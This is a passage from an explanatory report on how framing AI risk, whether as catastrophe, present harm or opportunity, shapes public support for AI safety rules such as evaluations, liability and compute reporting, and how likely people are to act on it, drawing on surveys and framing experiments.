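Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies changed much less. It averaged 41.7 in the control group, fell by 4.2 points after the positive texts and rose by 5.4 after the negative ones. Brodeur and colleagues had predicted both directions in advance, so they used one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. By this more lenient standard, the rise is significant (p = 0.027), but the fall still is not (p = 0.069). The abstract's statement that positive messages lowered support for regulation is therefore stronger than the comparison with the control group supports. The difference of almost ten points between the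 positive and negative groups is much clearer. As with the robot tax, the two messages led to different opinions, but it is less clear which message caused the difference.

The positive texts clearly raised support for public subsidies for AI-enabled heating, ventilation and air conditioning, by 15.4 points from a control average of 6.7 (p < 0.0001). The negative texts lowered support by 6.3 points, but that drop is not statistically significant without adjustments for participants' backgrounds.

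Brodeur and colleagues raise the possibility that the rise was large because the message closely matched the policy. The positive texts described how AI saves energy in buildings, and the subsidy would pay for equipment that does this. The regulation question covered AI companies in general, which the positive texts did not discuss. If they are right, a positive message increases support most for the product it praises, and not every policy that favours AI would gain as much.

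Negative texts that discussed only electricity use made readers 10.5 points more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity, while the positive texts produced no corresponding gain in optimism. This supports the idea that one worry about AI can lead to others, at least when the first is about a present harm. It doesn't show that a warning about extinction would raise other worries in the same way.

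*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* tested optimistic and pessimistic framings in an experiment within a nationally representative survey. People who saw AI presented as "social progress" supported AI as a whole more than those who saw it presented as a "Pandora's box". The survey measured support with questions about developing, funding and banning AI. Pictures made no difference, even those of menacing robots from films.

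### Fear and hope about catastrophe

None of these optimistic messages was about safety. Johanna Roniger, in a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, tested optimism about safety on 1,200 Americans. A control group read nothing. The others read one of three articles, each of which explained that powerful future AI systems could cause a catastrophe through misuse or by escaping control. The fear article covered only the risks, the hope article gave more space to promising work on reducing them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

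The fear article raised the perceived risk of extinction the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. Among readers of the fear article, 9% rated that risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group.

Roniger then asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI, much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Readers of all three articles supported this more than the control group did. Support was highest among readers of the hope article, but the differences between the three articles were small enough to be due to chance. The result suggests that hope raises support at least as much as fear does, but it is weaker evidence that hope raises support more.

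The fear article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development. People were more likely to support a pause if they felt more fear and less likely if they felt more hope.

Roniger also looked for the reasons behind the results. Participants who felt more fear tended to support regulation more, as did those who believed more strongly that it would work, though participants found the fear article less credible than the others. These links with support are only correlations, because Roniger randomly assigned the articles but not the feelings or beliefs people had after reading them. People who already favoured regulation may have thought it effective for that reason. The study also used only one article for each emotional tone, so some other feature of the writing could have affected the results. Roniger adds that the study tested too many things without firm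 hypotheses and asks readers to treat its results with caution.

### Hope about a solution and optimism about the technology

The finding that hopeful messages increase support for regulation doesn't contradict the finding that optimistic messages reduce it, because the messages had different content. Roniger's hope article presented AI as dangerous but said that something could be done about it. The optimistic speech about jobs told people that AI was good for them and that fears about it were misplaced.

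A simple model shows why optimistic and pessimistic messages should have opposite effects on demand for regulation. Suppose a person expects unregulated AI to cause damage D, and a rule would prevent a share r of that damage at a cost C, which includes any benefits of AI that the rule would delay. The person has reason to support the rule if r × D is greater than C.

Suppose someone puts the damage from AI (D) at 100, the share a rule would prevent (r) at 0.1 and the rule's cost (C) at 15. The rule would prevent 10 units of damage at a cost of 15, so this person opposes it. A frightening article that doubles D to 200 makes the rule worthwhile, since it would now prevent 20 units. An article about promising safety work might raise D only to 130 but raise r to 0.3, and the rule would then prevent 39 units. A speech about AI's benefits lowers D, and it raises C because a delay now seems to sacrifice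 more.

In the model, fear might also increase support for a pause more than hope does, because a pause appeals most to people who think ordinary rules would leave a great deal of damage unprevented. With the same invented numbers, the unprevented damage is 90 before reading either article, 180 after the frightening one and 91 after the hopeful one. The hopeful article makes the ordinary rule look much better but barely changes the case for a drastic measure such as a pause.

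In the pessimistic speech about jobs, the politician predicted that workers would suffer but also promised to protect them, so the speech could have raised both D and r. That makes it closer to Roniger's mixed article than to the fear article, although it was about a different danger.

In the European survey data in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, support for legal rules was correlated with judgements of current policy, which is compatible with the model. The data also show a correlation between fearing that AI might become uncontrollable and regarding existing rules as insufficient.

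A cleaner test would randomly assign people to read one of four texts, each giving a good or bad forecast, with or without a credible remedy. None of the experiments described here did this, so the explanation based on two kinds of hope is, for now, a reasonable interpretation of separate studies with different subjects, questions and samples.

The table shows the main results. The rows about jobs come from Battiston and colleagues, those about energy from Brodeur and colleagues, and those about catastrophe from Roniger. Effects are relative to a control group unless otherwise stated. The figures for jobs are in percentage points and those for energy are in points on a scale from −100 to +100, so their sizes are not comparable.

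| Frame | Outcome | Effect | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs: optimistic | Wants intervention | −2.6 | No group differences after about two months |
| Jobs: pessimistic | Wants intervention | +6.7 | No group differences after about two months |
| Jobs: balanced | Wants intervention | +4.0 | No group differences after about two months |
| Jobs: optimistic | Innovation tax credits | +3.3 | No group differences after about two months |
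| Jobs: pessimistic compared with optimistic | Robot tax | Higher (p < 0.001) | No group differences after about two months |
| Jobs: optimistic | Willing to sign a petition | −3.0 | Not tested |
| Jobs: pessimistic | Willing to sign a petition | No clear change | Not tested |
| Jobs: balanced | Willing to sign a petition | −3.5 | Not tested |
| Energy: positive | Stricter regulation | −4.2, not significant | Not tested |
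| Energy: negative | Stricter regulation | +5.4 | Not tested |
| Energy: positive | Subsidies for AI-enabled heating and cooling | +15.4 | Not tested |
| Energy: negative | Subsidies for AI-enabled heating and cooling | −6.3, sensitive to method | Not tested |
| Catastrophe: fear, hope or mixed | Federal agency for AI | Higher after all three; hope highest, but not clearly | Not tested |
| Catastrophe: fear | Six-month pause | Largest rise of the three articles | Not tested |

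### How long the effects last

Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of their participants again in December 2024 and January 2025, a couple of months after the first survey, about intervention and the nine policies. The groups no longer differed on intervention (p = 0.80) or on any of the policies (p > 0.30 for each).

The follow-up was much smaller than the original survey, so it could have missed a modest remaining effect. If the 2,991 people were divided evenly among the four groups, each group had about 750 members, and the margin of error on a difference between two groups was roughly plus or minus five points. The follow-up would probably have detected the effect if it were still 6.7 points, but could easily have missed it if it had shrunk to three. The data therefore suggest that the effect shrank substantially, but don't prove that it disappeared.

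The fading has several possible causes. Battiston and colleagues cite earlier work which found that priming people to think about something wears off faster than giving them information, and the speeches contained predictions and promises but few facts. A lot also happened between the two surveys, including Donald Trump's election and the collapse of Germany's government, and about 40% of the participants read at least one article or blog post on AI or automation in that time. This news reached all four groups alike and may have outweighed the effect of a three-paragraph speech.

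The petitions could also have narrowed the differences. Towards the end of the first survey, everyone saw the titles of all three and could open them to read arguments for and against AI. People in the control group might therefore have read much the same arguments as people who had been given a speech by the time they finished.

A message that raises support for only a few days could be enough if a vote or public consultation is days away. A legislature may take a year to pass a bill, and campaigners would have to keep repeating the message during that time. No experiment here tested repeated or competing messages, and Brodeur and colleagues list repetition and durability among the questions for future research.

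## Public support for evaluations, liability and compute reporting under different framings

Battiston and colleagues left evaluations, liability and compute reporting off their list of policies. Pollsters have asked about some of these measures directly and usually find majorities in favour. But high support alone doesn't show whether a framing helps one measure more than another.

### How a frame could change priorities

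A framing changes the public's priorities between two safety measures only if its effects on support for them differ, with each effect measured in percentage points relative to a control group. If the effects are equal, the framing changes only the total amount of support.

The following numbers are invented.

| Measure | Control group | After catastrophe frame | τ | After opportunity frame | τ |
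|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | 68% | 69% | +1 | 65% | −3 |
| Evaluations | 66% | 72% | +6 | 63% | −3 |
| Compute reporting | 55% | 61% | +6 | 52% | −3 |

The opportunity frame lowers support for every measure by three points, so the order stays the same. The catastrophe frame raises support for evaluations by five points more than it raises support for liability. Since liability led by only two points, evaluations move into first place. Compute reporting gains as much as evaluations but remains third.

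If 90% of people already support a measure, a frame can raise its support by at most ten points. A frame may therefore seem to favour a less popular measure only because support for that measure can rise further. Asking people to rank the measures, or to divide a fixed budget among them, would avoid much of this problem.

Detecting differences between effects also requires large samples. Suppose support starts at 50%, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of three points at the usual 5% significance level. Each group needs about 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.25) ÷ 0.03², or 4,360 people. The 7.85 comes from the significance level and the 80% chance of detection, and each 0.25 is the variance of a yes-or-no answer at 50% support.

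Researchers need four groups to detect a three-point difference between a frame's effects on two measures if different people answer about each, because each measure needs its own frame and control groups. The four variances add up to 1, so each group needs about 8,700 people, and the whole study about 35,000. If everyone answers about both measures, and the two answers have a correlation of 0.5, two groups of about 4,360 are enough. However, people may then answer the second question to be consistent with the first.

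### Evaluations

The AI Policy Institute, an American organisation that works to turn public concern about AI into policy, ran one of the most detailed recent polls on evaluations. It surveyed 1,007 likely voters through opt-in online panels on 10 and 11 June 2026. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), reports that support for federal oversight of advanced AI ranged from 59% to 78% across "eight framings". The table gives key phrases from the published questionnaire, *AI Toplines* (2026).

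| Question | For oversight | Against, or for the alternative | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies "would be mandated to implement safety measures and security standards", or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| "Focus more on AI safety review" or "Focus more on AI opportunity" | 69% | 19% | 12% |
| "Safety review" or "Light-touch oversight" | 68% | 20% | 12% |
| "Required review" or "Voluntary review" | 65% | 22% | 14% |
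| "Government-led safety standards" or "Company-led safety standards" | 62% | 24% | 14% |
| A bill requiring companies "to conduct safety tests before releasing these systems to the public" | 71% | 13% | 16% |
| "Formal safety review for advanced AI models" | 65% | 19% | 15% |
| "Government safety testing on AI models" | 59% | 23% | 18% |

Some questions are about who sets the standards and others are about whether companies must take part, so the 19-point range reflects both the effect of wording and people's opinions of different proposals.

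The last three rows are the easiest to compare, because each question describes one proposal, gives an argument on each side and asks for support or opposition. The question about the least popular proposal lists the most dangers, naming "cyberattacks, bioweapons, nuclear attacks, or other dangerous uses". The question about the most popular one mentions only large-scale harm and the use of AI as a weapon. Frightening details may have reduced support, but other differences could also explain the gap. Government experts do the testing in the least popular proposal, whereas companies do it in the most popular one. The question about the most popular proposal also comes much later in the published questionnaire, after statements about losing control of AI, which may have made people more cautious.

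The institute says it tested several wordings in "split-sample experiments", in which different groups got different versions. But the published results list no separate sample sizes for any of the eight questions, although they do for two other questions that only some people answered. Even if the institute had randomly split its sample in half, an effect would have had to be about nine percentage points for the survey to have an 80% chance of detecting it. To have the same chance of detecting a difference between effects on two measures, with four groups of about 250, that difference would have had to be almost 18 points.

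The question about "AI opportunity" comes closest to comparing two frames directly. People read that some leaders wanted to help American companies innovate quickly, and that some officials had more recently become worried about national security. They then chose safety review over opportunity by 69% to 19%. Everyone read both views, so the result shows which approach people preferred, but not how either message alone would have changed their support for testing.

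Support looks higher still for tests that target present harms. In *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland asked 1,202 adults about AI programs that help decide who gets a loan, a job or medical cover. Of these adults, 79% favoured compulsory tests before release, in which the government or an independent body would check the programs for bias, weak security and violations of the law. Audits of programs already in use had 78% support.

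Much of the gap in support between tests for bias (79%) and tests for bioweapons (59%) may come from the surveys' answer options. Nearly everyone in the Maryland survey chose "favor" or "oppose", while 18% of the AI Policy Institute's respondents weren't sure about government testing. Among those with an opinion, 72% supported government testing, and 85% supported the bill that required companies to run tests.

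Support may also depend on whether a question includes opposing arguments. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a survey of 1,690 adults, which the polling company funded itself and ran a week after the AI Policy Institute's survey. It found that 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 89% supported making companies publish their safety-test results. The questions included no argument against either measure, and respondents had no neutral option.

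The Maryland researchers, by contrast, presented five arguments for compulsory tests and five against. Most people found all ten convincing. The most persuasive argument in favour, which 47% found "very convincing", described software that had wrongly accused thousands of people of unemployment fraud. Only 33% said the same of an argument that AI treats racial minorities, older people and women worse. Both arguments use a present-harm frame, so an argument's persuasiveness may depend on its example as well as its frame. But participants read all the arguments before giving their final answer, and a convincing argument may not change anyone's mind if most people already agree with it.

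### Liability

One argument against testing in the Maryland survey was that it is unnecessary because a company whose program causes harm "will be held legally liable". Although 62% found this convincing, a large majority then favoured compulsory tests. People who support holding companies liable apparently don't see that as a reason to skip the tests.

Support for liability varies widely from poll to poll. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) gave 2,000 Americans two statements in September 2025. One said that people harmed by faulty AI recommendations should be able to hold developers or deployers liable for damages. The other said that Congress should protect AI companies from liability for unintended harm, "for instance helping someone build or use a biological or chemical weapon". The first was preferred by 59% of respondents and the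 second by 20%, while 21% were unsure.

That question frames the two sides differently. The statement for liability describes an ordinary harm, a faulty recommendation, while agreeing with the statement against it means shielding a company that has helped someone make a chemical weapon. Few people would want to do that, whatever they thought of liability in general. It would be fairer to give one random group the weapons example and another the faulty recommendation, then ask both the same question about liability.

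Support for liability was higher in a poll that asked about harm to children. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), an American think tank that promotes marriage and family life, found that 90% of Americans thought AI companies should be open to legal action if their products contributed to suicide, sexual exploitation, psychosis or addiction among children. Agreement was 87% among Trump voters and 95% among Harris voters. In an earlier poll, *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*, the AI Policy Institute found that 73% of voters would hold companies liable for harms from the technology they create.

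These figures suggest that a sympathetic victim raises support for liability, as advocates of the present-harm frame might expect. The evidence is weak because the polls differ in date, sample and question wording, and because agreeing with a single statement is easier than choosing between two.

When Demand Progress asked the same people about testing, 76% wanted companies to prove that their systems were safe before release, compared with the 59% who chose liability. Among respondents who weren't unsure, the figures are 86% and 75%. The gap may reflect a real preference for preventing harm over paying for it afterwards, but only the liability question included an opposing argument.

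*Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*, a survey report from the Institute for Family Studies, found that voters agreed more strongly with statements about AI by Pope Leo XIV and the Republican senator Josh Hawley than with one by the technology investor Marc Andreessen. The survey also found support for holding AI companies liable. The ranking reflects agreement with each statement rather than its effect on policy preferences, so it can't show whether the pope's words would increase support for liability more than support for evaluations.

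*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) reports a liability experiment in which people act as jurors in cases about harm from generative AI and divide the blame among those involved. It tests whether jurors assign fault differently when they know the legal consequences. Under contributory negligence, for example, a victim who is even slightly to blame may receive nothing. The experiment doesn't test catastrophe or opportunity frames. If these frames did influence juries, they could change how much AI companies pay for accidents without any change in statute.

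### Compute reporting

Pollsters have asked much less about compute reporting. None of the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 questions covered a duty to report training runs, and the closest proposals in other surveys differ from it in important ways.

The Maryland researchers asked whether AI companies should have to tell the government, on request, how they had trained a program. After arguments on both sides, 74% said yes. The disclosure would include a summary of the training data and how the company had obtained it, but the proposal didn't mention computing power. One argument in favour was that companies might have used private health records or videos of children without consent, a present harm that a report on floating-point operations would not reveal. The 74% is therefore a rough guide to support for disclosure to the government, but a poor estimate of support for compute reporting.

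Levels of support for pre-release tests, audits and this disclosure rule were within five points of each other. A frame that shifted support for one a few points more than for another could easily change their order. But about three quarters of the public supported each measure, so the order might not matter to a politician.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analyses the 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, in which 1,099 American adults rated a much stricter hardware proposal, a global ban on data centres large enough to train AI that is smarter than humans. Average support was 4.64 on a scale from 1 to 7, almost the same as the 4.66 for a ban on developing smarter-than-human AI at all. Many people may have judged both proposals by their aim and thought little about computing power as a means. If so, a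 frame that raised concern about powerful AI might increase support for compute reporting only if someone explained how the reports would reduce the danger.

Public support for banning new data centres also depends heavily on the alternative. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 57% preferred a ban in their community when the alternative was to allow data centres with no AI-specific rules. Support for the ban fell to 38% when the alternative included safety requirements, transparency rules and help for displaced workers. The wording of the ban was identical, so the 19-point drop reflects the change in the alternative. Campaigners who looked only at support for the ban might mistake such a drop for a framing effect.

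### Safety, innovation and the choice between rules

An experiment avoids some of these problems by randomly varying the features of a rule. *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, published in July 2026 by the political scientists Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025.

Participants saw nine pairs of imaginary regulations, three each on AI at work, in policing and in war. The regulations varied in their aim (safety or innovation), who would write them (governments or technology firms) and where they would apply (nationally or internationally). In this conjoint experiment, the researchers combined the features at random so they could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

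People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a regulation if it aimed at safety than if it aimed at innovation. This preference was about four times as large as the preference for government over company rules, or for international over national ones. It was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States. In China it was in the same direction but not statistically significant (p = 0.072). Even the less popular features received average ratings above the midpoint of the scale.

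The 12-point gap is a causal estimate of the effect of a regulation's stated purpose, not of how AI risk is framed. Before participants made their choices, the researchers gave them all the same balanced account of AI's benefits and risks, so that nobody started out with only one side in mind. A framing experiment would give people different accounts. None of the regulations specified evaluations, liability or compute reporting.

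People with high incomes, university-level education and professional or managerial jobs had a weaker preference for safety over innovation than everyone else, and a stronger preference for government rules over company rules. Many legislators and donors belong to this group. The experiment didn't test whether they also respond differently to opportunity frames, but if they do, surveys of the general public would be a poor guide to how such messages affect laws and grants.

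*UK Compass*, a report on a December 2025 survey of 2,774 adults in Britain, found that people's choice between safety and economic opportunity depends on the policy. They took the pro-regulation side on independent oversight, child safety, copyright and digital sovereignty by ratios of between three to one and seven to one, but were almost evenly split on digital identity and on sharing health-service data with technology companies.

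Approval is also a weak sign of priority when people can approve of everything. *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* reports a June 2026 Verasight survey in which about 1,000 adults could tick every policy on a list of AI policies that they would ask policymakers to adopt. Only 39.9% ticked the most popular one, a tax to fund a dividend for citizens. Ticking a box takes a little more initiative than answering yes to a question, and this alone seems enough to bring support far below the 89% that Verasight found for safety-test disclosure in the same month.

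### Perceived risk and the strength of the rules

Bullock and colleagues looked at whether people who see more danger in AI also want stronger rules. They measured perceived risk by combining answers to four statements, one about human extinction and the others about harm to the respondent, to people in the United States and to future generations. They compared support for softer measures, such as campaigns and regulation to slow AI down, with support for bans on smarter-than-human AI, the data centres that could train it, and sentient machines.

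Perceived risk was the strongest predictor of support for both slowing AI and bans. A rise of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary) in perceived risk went with a rise of 0.49 standard deviations in support for slowing AI and 0.59 in support for bans. These figures are adjusted for demographics and for trust in government, companies and AI itself. People who trusted the government more tended to support both. People who trusted AI companies more were less supportive of slowing AI, but no less supportive of bans once the analysis included perceived risk.

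The survey measured beliefs and preferences at the same time, so the larger figure for bans doesn't establish that fear raises support for drastic measures more than for mild ones. Fear may have led people to want bans, or people who already disliked AI may have agreed with every negative statement about it. The risk measure also combines extinction with other harms, so it doesn't indicate which kind of warning would matter more.

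If the link between perceived risk and support were entirely causal, a warning that raised perceived risk by 0.2 standard deviations would raise support for slowing AI by about 0.10 standard deviations and support for bans by 0.12. The gap between these two effects is one percentage point on a yes-or-no question with 50% support. An experiment with separate groups for each measure would need about 78,500 people per cell to detect that gap reliably, so a study of ordinary size could easily miss it.

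The German data behind *Understanding support for AI regulation* give even less reason to expect a person's general view of AI to predict support for rules. In June 2023, interviewers telephoned 1,506 people and asked whether they saw AI as a risk, an opportunity or both. About 90% wanted legal requirements for AI. In the researchers' statistical model, seeing AI as a risk or an opportunity accounted for 0.0% of the variation in support for legal requirements. Opinions on whether the EU's proposed rules were strict enough accounted for 33%, and voting intention for 13%.

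When nine in ten people say AI needs regulation, there is little variation to explain. People differed more on how strict the rules should be. Among those who strongly agreed that AI might become uncontrollable, 48% thought the EU's rules weren't strict enough, compared with 17% of those who strongly disagreed. Fear of losing control was therefore much more strongly associated with wanting stricter rules than with wanting any rules. If the same holds for framing, pollsters who ask only whether AI needs regulation could miss most of a message's effect.

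The researchers also modelled the two outlooks separately. Voting intention accounted for 21% of the variation in support for legal requirements among people who saw AI as a risk, including those who saw both sides, but had no direct link to support among those who saw it as an opportunity. Warnings about AI could therefore reach a more partisan audience than hopeful messages do, although these are correlations from before AI became a major election issue.

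### Pollsters who favour regulation

Several of these figures come from organisations with a stake in the result. The AI Policy Institute describes its research as independent but argues for government action on AI. Demand Progress is a campaign group. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, which draws on a survey of almost 6,200 Americans, the Institute for Family Studies refers to its own earlier public warnings. Such groups choose which questions to ask and which results to promote. One of the family institute's reports is headlined *By 20 to 1 Americans Want the White House to Safety Test*, a far more lopsided result than the 59% to 23% the AI Policy Institute found on government testing only a month later.

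A survey can be accurate even if its sponsor has an interest in the outcome. The AI Policy Institute published its full questionnaire and included objections to regulation in many of its questions. University of Maryland researchers set out both sides at greater length and found similarly large majorities for testing. Sponsorship is a bigger worry for the exact percentages, and for comparisons between measures when the sponsor has attached a frightening example to only one answer.

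### What nobody has tested

Of evaluations, liability and compute reporting, evaluations are the measure for which public support has come closest to being properly tested under catastrophe frames. Roniger's articles raised support for a federal AI agency, which would presumably rely on evaluations. But none of the articles framed AI as an opportunity, and an agency is a broader measure than a requirement to run evaluations.

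No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to catastrophe and opportunity frames and measured their support for liability or compute reporting. Campaign consultants have tested messages in other ways. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), for example, recommends a story that starts with current problems and ends with future catastrophe, but its focus groups can't measure how much framing changes support for each measure.

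A conjoint experiment like Lundgren and Tallberg's could fill the gap. Researchers would randomly assign participants to a catastrophe, present-harm or opportunity frame, or to no message, and then ask them to choose between regulations that differed in whether they required evaluations, liability or compute reports. If participants instead answered yes or no to each of the three measures, and their answers had a correlation of 0.5, the four groups would need about 17,400 people in total to detect a difference of three percentage points between a frame's effects on two measures. That is only about a fifth more than Lundgren and Tallberg recruited.

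## Which warnings lead people to act

Large majorities of Americans tell pollsters they want safety tests for AI, but few choose a candidate based on the issue. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Of those polled, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues.

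A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI as a top issue, which leaves about 2% who thought it likely and did name AI. So roughly 7% of those who expected extinction made AI a priority (the figure is imprecise because of rounding), hardly more than the 6% of all voters who did. Believing that AI may end humanity seems to have had very little to do with treating it as a political priority.

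Five days before the November elections, Saad (2026) reported in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* that the economy, health care and the war with Iran still led American voters' priorities, ahead of AI. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) describes a survey in which living costs ranked well ahead of AI, and a separate poll in which 72% of people opposed an AI data centre in their own community.

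### Why majority support may not produce a law

Suppose a legislator represents 100,000 voters, of whom 70% favour a bill making evaluations compulsory and 20% oppose it. If 1% of the supporters would change their vote over the issue, opposing the bill puts 700 votes at risk. If 6% of the opponents would, backing it puts 1,200 at risk, so the legislator is safer siding with the minority.

In this invented district, a campaign that raised support from 70% to 80% by winning over undecided voters would add only 100 votes. A campaign that raised the issue's salience without changing opinion, so that 2% of existing supporters based their vote on it instead of 1%, would add 700 votes and reverse the legislator's calculation.

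Companies can also pay lobbyists whether or not the public is following an issue. Philip Trippenbach and three co-authors argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that elites and institutions mostly determine policy when the public gives an issue little attention. They expect this to favour the technology industry in the United States.

Some advocates of the catastrophe frame agree that the public doesn't give AI risk enough priority. Rob Wiblin works for 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that encourages people to work on AI risk. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (2026), he writes that large majorities already want AI developed more carefully, but that the issue "isn't yet extremely important to them". He wants readers to change this by speaking openly about catastrophe to friends, on social media and to their representatives. Trippenbach and his co-authors also want the public to give the issue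 more priority, but they think talk of extinction is a poor way to achieve that.

### A contest between 18 messages

Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

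The study used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each person saw four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling. They did this 15 times, with a new random set each time. On average, each person saw each message about 3.3 times, and each message appeared about 3,540 times across the whole sample.

Someone who picks the best and worst of four messages settles five of the six possible comparisons between them. If A is the best and D is the worst, only the order of B and C remains unknown. Making these two picks is easier than ranking 18 messages at once. It also prevents people from giving every message top marks, as they can on a rating scale.

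The simplest way to score a message is:

score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) ÷ times shown

Suppose a message about jobs appears 3,500 times, and people pick it as the best 1,200 times and as the worst 500 times. Its score is (1,200 − 500) ÷ 3,500, or +0.20. If the counts were reversed, it would score −0.20. People pick exactly one best and one worst message from each set, so one message can score above zero only if another scores below zero. If all the messages appear equally often, their scores average zero.

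MaxDiff therefore ranks messages without measuring how much each one changes support for a policy. If a jobs message would raise support for compulsory evaluations by ten percentage points and an extinction message by nine, and people's picks matched those effects, the extinction message would rank lower. It would also rank lower if the effects were one point and zero, although neither message would then help a campaign much. Telling these situations apart requires a control group and a question about evaluations, and the message test had neither.

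People may also misjudge what would persuade them. In Roniger's experiment, participants found the fear article less credible than the hopeful and mixed ones, but it raised support for a six-month pause the most. A MaxDiff test of those articles could have ranked the fear article last.

### What the Americans picked

Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by messages about children. The three messages about children also had the most consistent scores. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored moderately well. People were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk scored lowest of all.

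The weapons messages also concern mass death, so they make it harder to conclude that catastrophe frames fail in general. They appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest participants. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that world events had raised these messages' scores. That may be right, but high living costs could also have raised the scores of the jobs messages. People may have rejected the idea of a machine escaping control more than the idea of a disaster.

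Existential risk came last or second to last of the six themes in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. This differs from the abstract, where it is described as the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics".

Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about a theme. One message, about an AI therapist that left someone unsure what was real, lowered the average score for mental health, which would otherwise have been about zero. A differently worded warning about extinction might also have done better, although the researchers found that theme mattered more than style.

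In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs, the winning theme, but rarely connected the danger to politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. This fits Battiston and colleagues' finding that a gloomy speech about jobs raised demand for government intervention but didn't make people more willing to sign a petition.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why extinction messages fail. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unrelated to their own experience. The researchers took these ideas from work on other subjects and acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that the ideas apply to AI.

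Nuclear war does not fit the theory easily, because it is deadly and unfamiliar to most people but still gave rise to a large protest movement. The researchers say that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack, succeeded in mobilising the public. They attribute this to people having seen pictures of Hiroshima and to many millions remembering the bombing of cities in the Second World War. If they are right, a serious AI accident could make warnings of catastrophe more effective by giving people something to remember.

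Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI risk. Another works for Blue State, an agency that designs campaigns, and the fourth works for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. People who design campaigns could gain if safety groups decided they needed new messages. But the authors advise against warnings of mortal danger even though they write that early warnings of this kind moved them to act on AI.

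### The British trial

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that researches protest movements, ran a test closer to what campaigners need. It randomised 3,467 British adults in a preregistered trial, reported in March 2026, and measured their willingness to act after they had read about AI harms. Secondary accounts of the trial give an index of mobilisation for each harm:

| Harm | Index |
|---|---|
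| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Job loss | 58 |
| Damage to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

These accounts give the scores but not the formula used to calculate them. The top score is exactly 100, which suggests that the researchers scaled the others relative to the most effective warning's score, and they could have done this in more than one way.

The scores may show each warning's effect as a percentage of the largest effect. If reading about environmental damage raised willingness to act by ten points over a control group, reading about extinction would then have raised it by 1.4 points. Or the scores may be averages across several outcomes, such as intending to protest and signing a petition, with the worst warning on each outcome set to 0 and the best to 100. A score of 14 would then mean that the extinction warning did badly on most outcomes but didn't come last on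 all of them.

Under the second formula, the real differences could be tiny. If the highest and lowest shares of people signing a petition were 27% and 25%, those two groups would score 100 and 0 on that outcome. Under either formula, a score of 14 does not mean that 14% of people were willing to act. It also doesn't show that the warning put people off, which would require a comparison with a control group.

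A gap of three or four percentage points between two warnings in the British trial could easily be chance. In its funding request on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to support, Social Change Lab planned eight groups with a total of about 1,600 participants in each of two countries. The British trial recruited more than twice that number. If it kept eight equal groups, each had about 430 people. When about a quarter of people sign a petition, the margin of error on the difference between two groups of that size is roughly plus or minus six points.

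More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. That is far above the roughly 3% in Battiston and colleagues' experiment, but the studies differed in country, subject and date, and perhaps in how easy it was to sign. The figure also covers the whole trial, so it doesn't show which warnings produced the signatures or how many people would have signed without reading anything.

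The risks that worry people most may not be the ones they are most willing to act on. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026), a newsletter about opposition to AI, reports that AI-enabled warfare caused the greatest concern in Social Change Lab's research, and infers that it is the risk most likely to start a protest movement. But environmental damage came top of the index. People may find autonomous weapons more frightening but not know what to do about them, whereas someone who objects to a data centre can attend a planning meeting.

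Environmental warnings also reach people who already belong to a movement. Climate Advocacy Lab's *AI Usage and Attitudes in the Climate Movement* (2026) found that even among climate advocates who used AI every day, 64% were concerned about its environmental effects. Such people already know how to organise a petition, which could help explain the high score in Britain, although the trial's participants were adults in general, not activists.

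Social Change Lab had views about the subject before it ran the trial. In a June 2025 opinion piece for Waging Nonviolence, it called for credible people who could explain AI threats "in human terms and move us to act". In its funding request, it offered to advise at least two advocacy organisations and brief at least five large funders. The Climate Emergency Fund was among its recent supporters, which is relevant when environmental harm ranks first. Preregistration limits how much these interests could affect the analysis, but the researchers still chose the texts that people read.

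### From present harms to rules for advanced AI

Many campaigners conclude from these results that they should use present harms to build public pressure and leave experts to turn that pressure into rules that also cover advanced AI.

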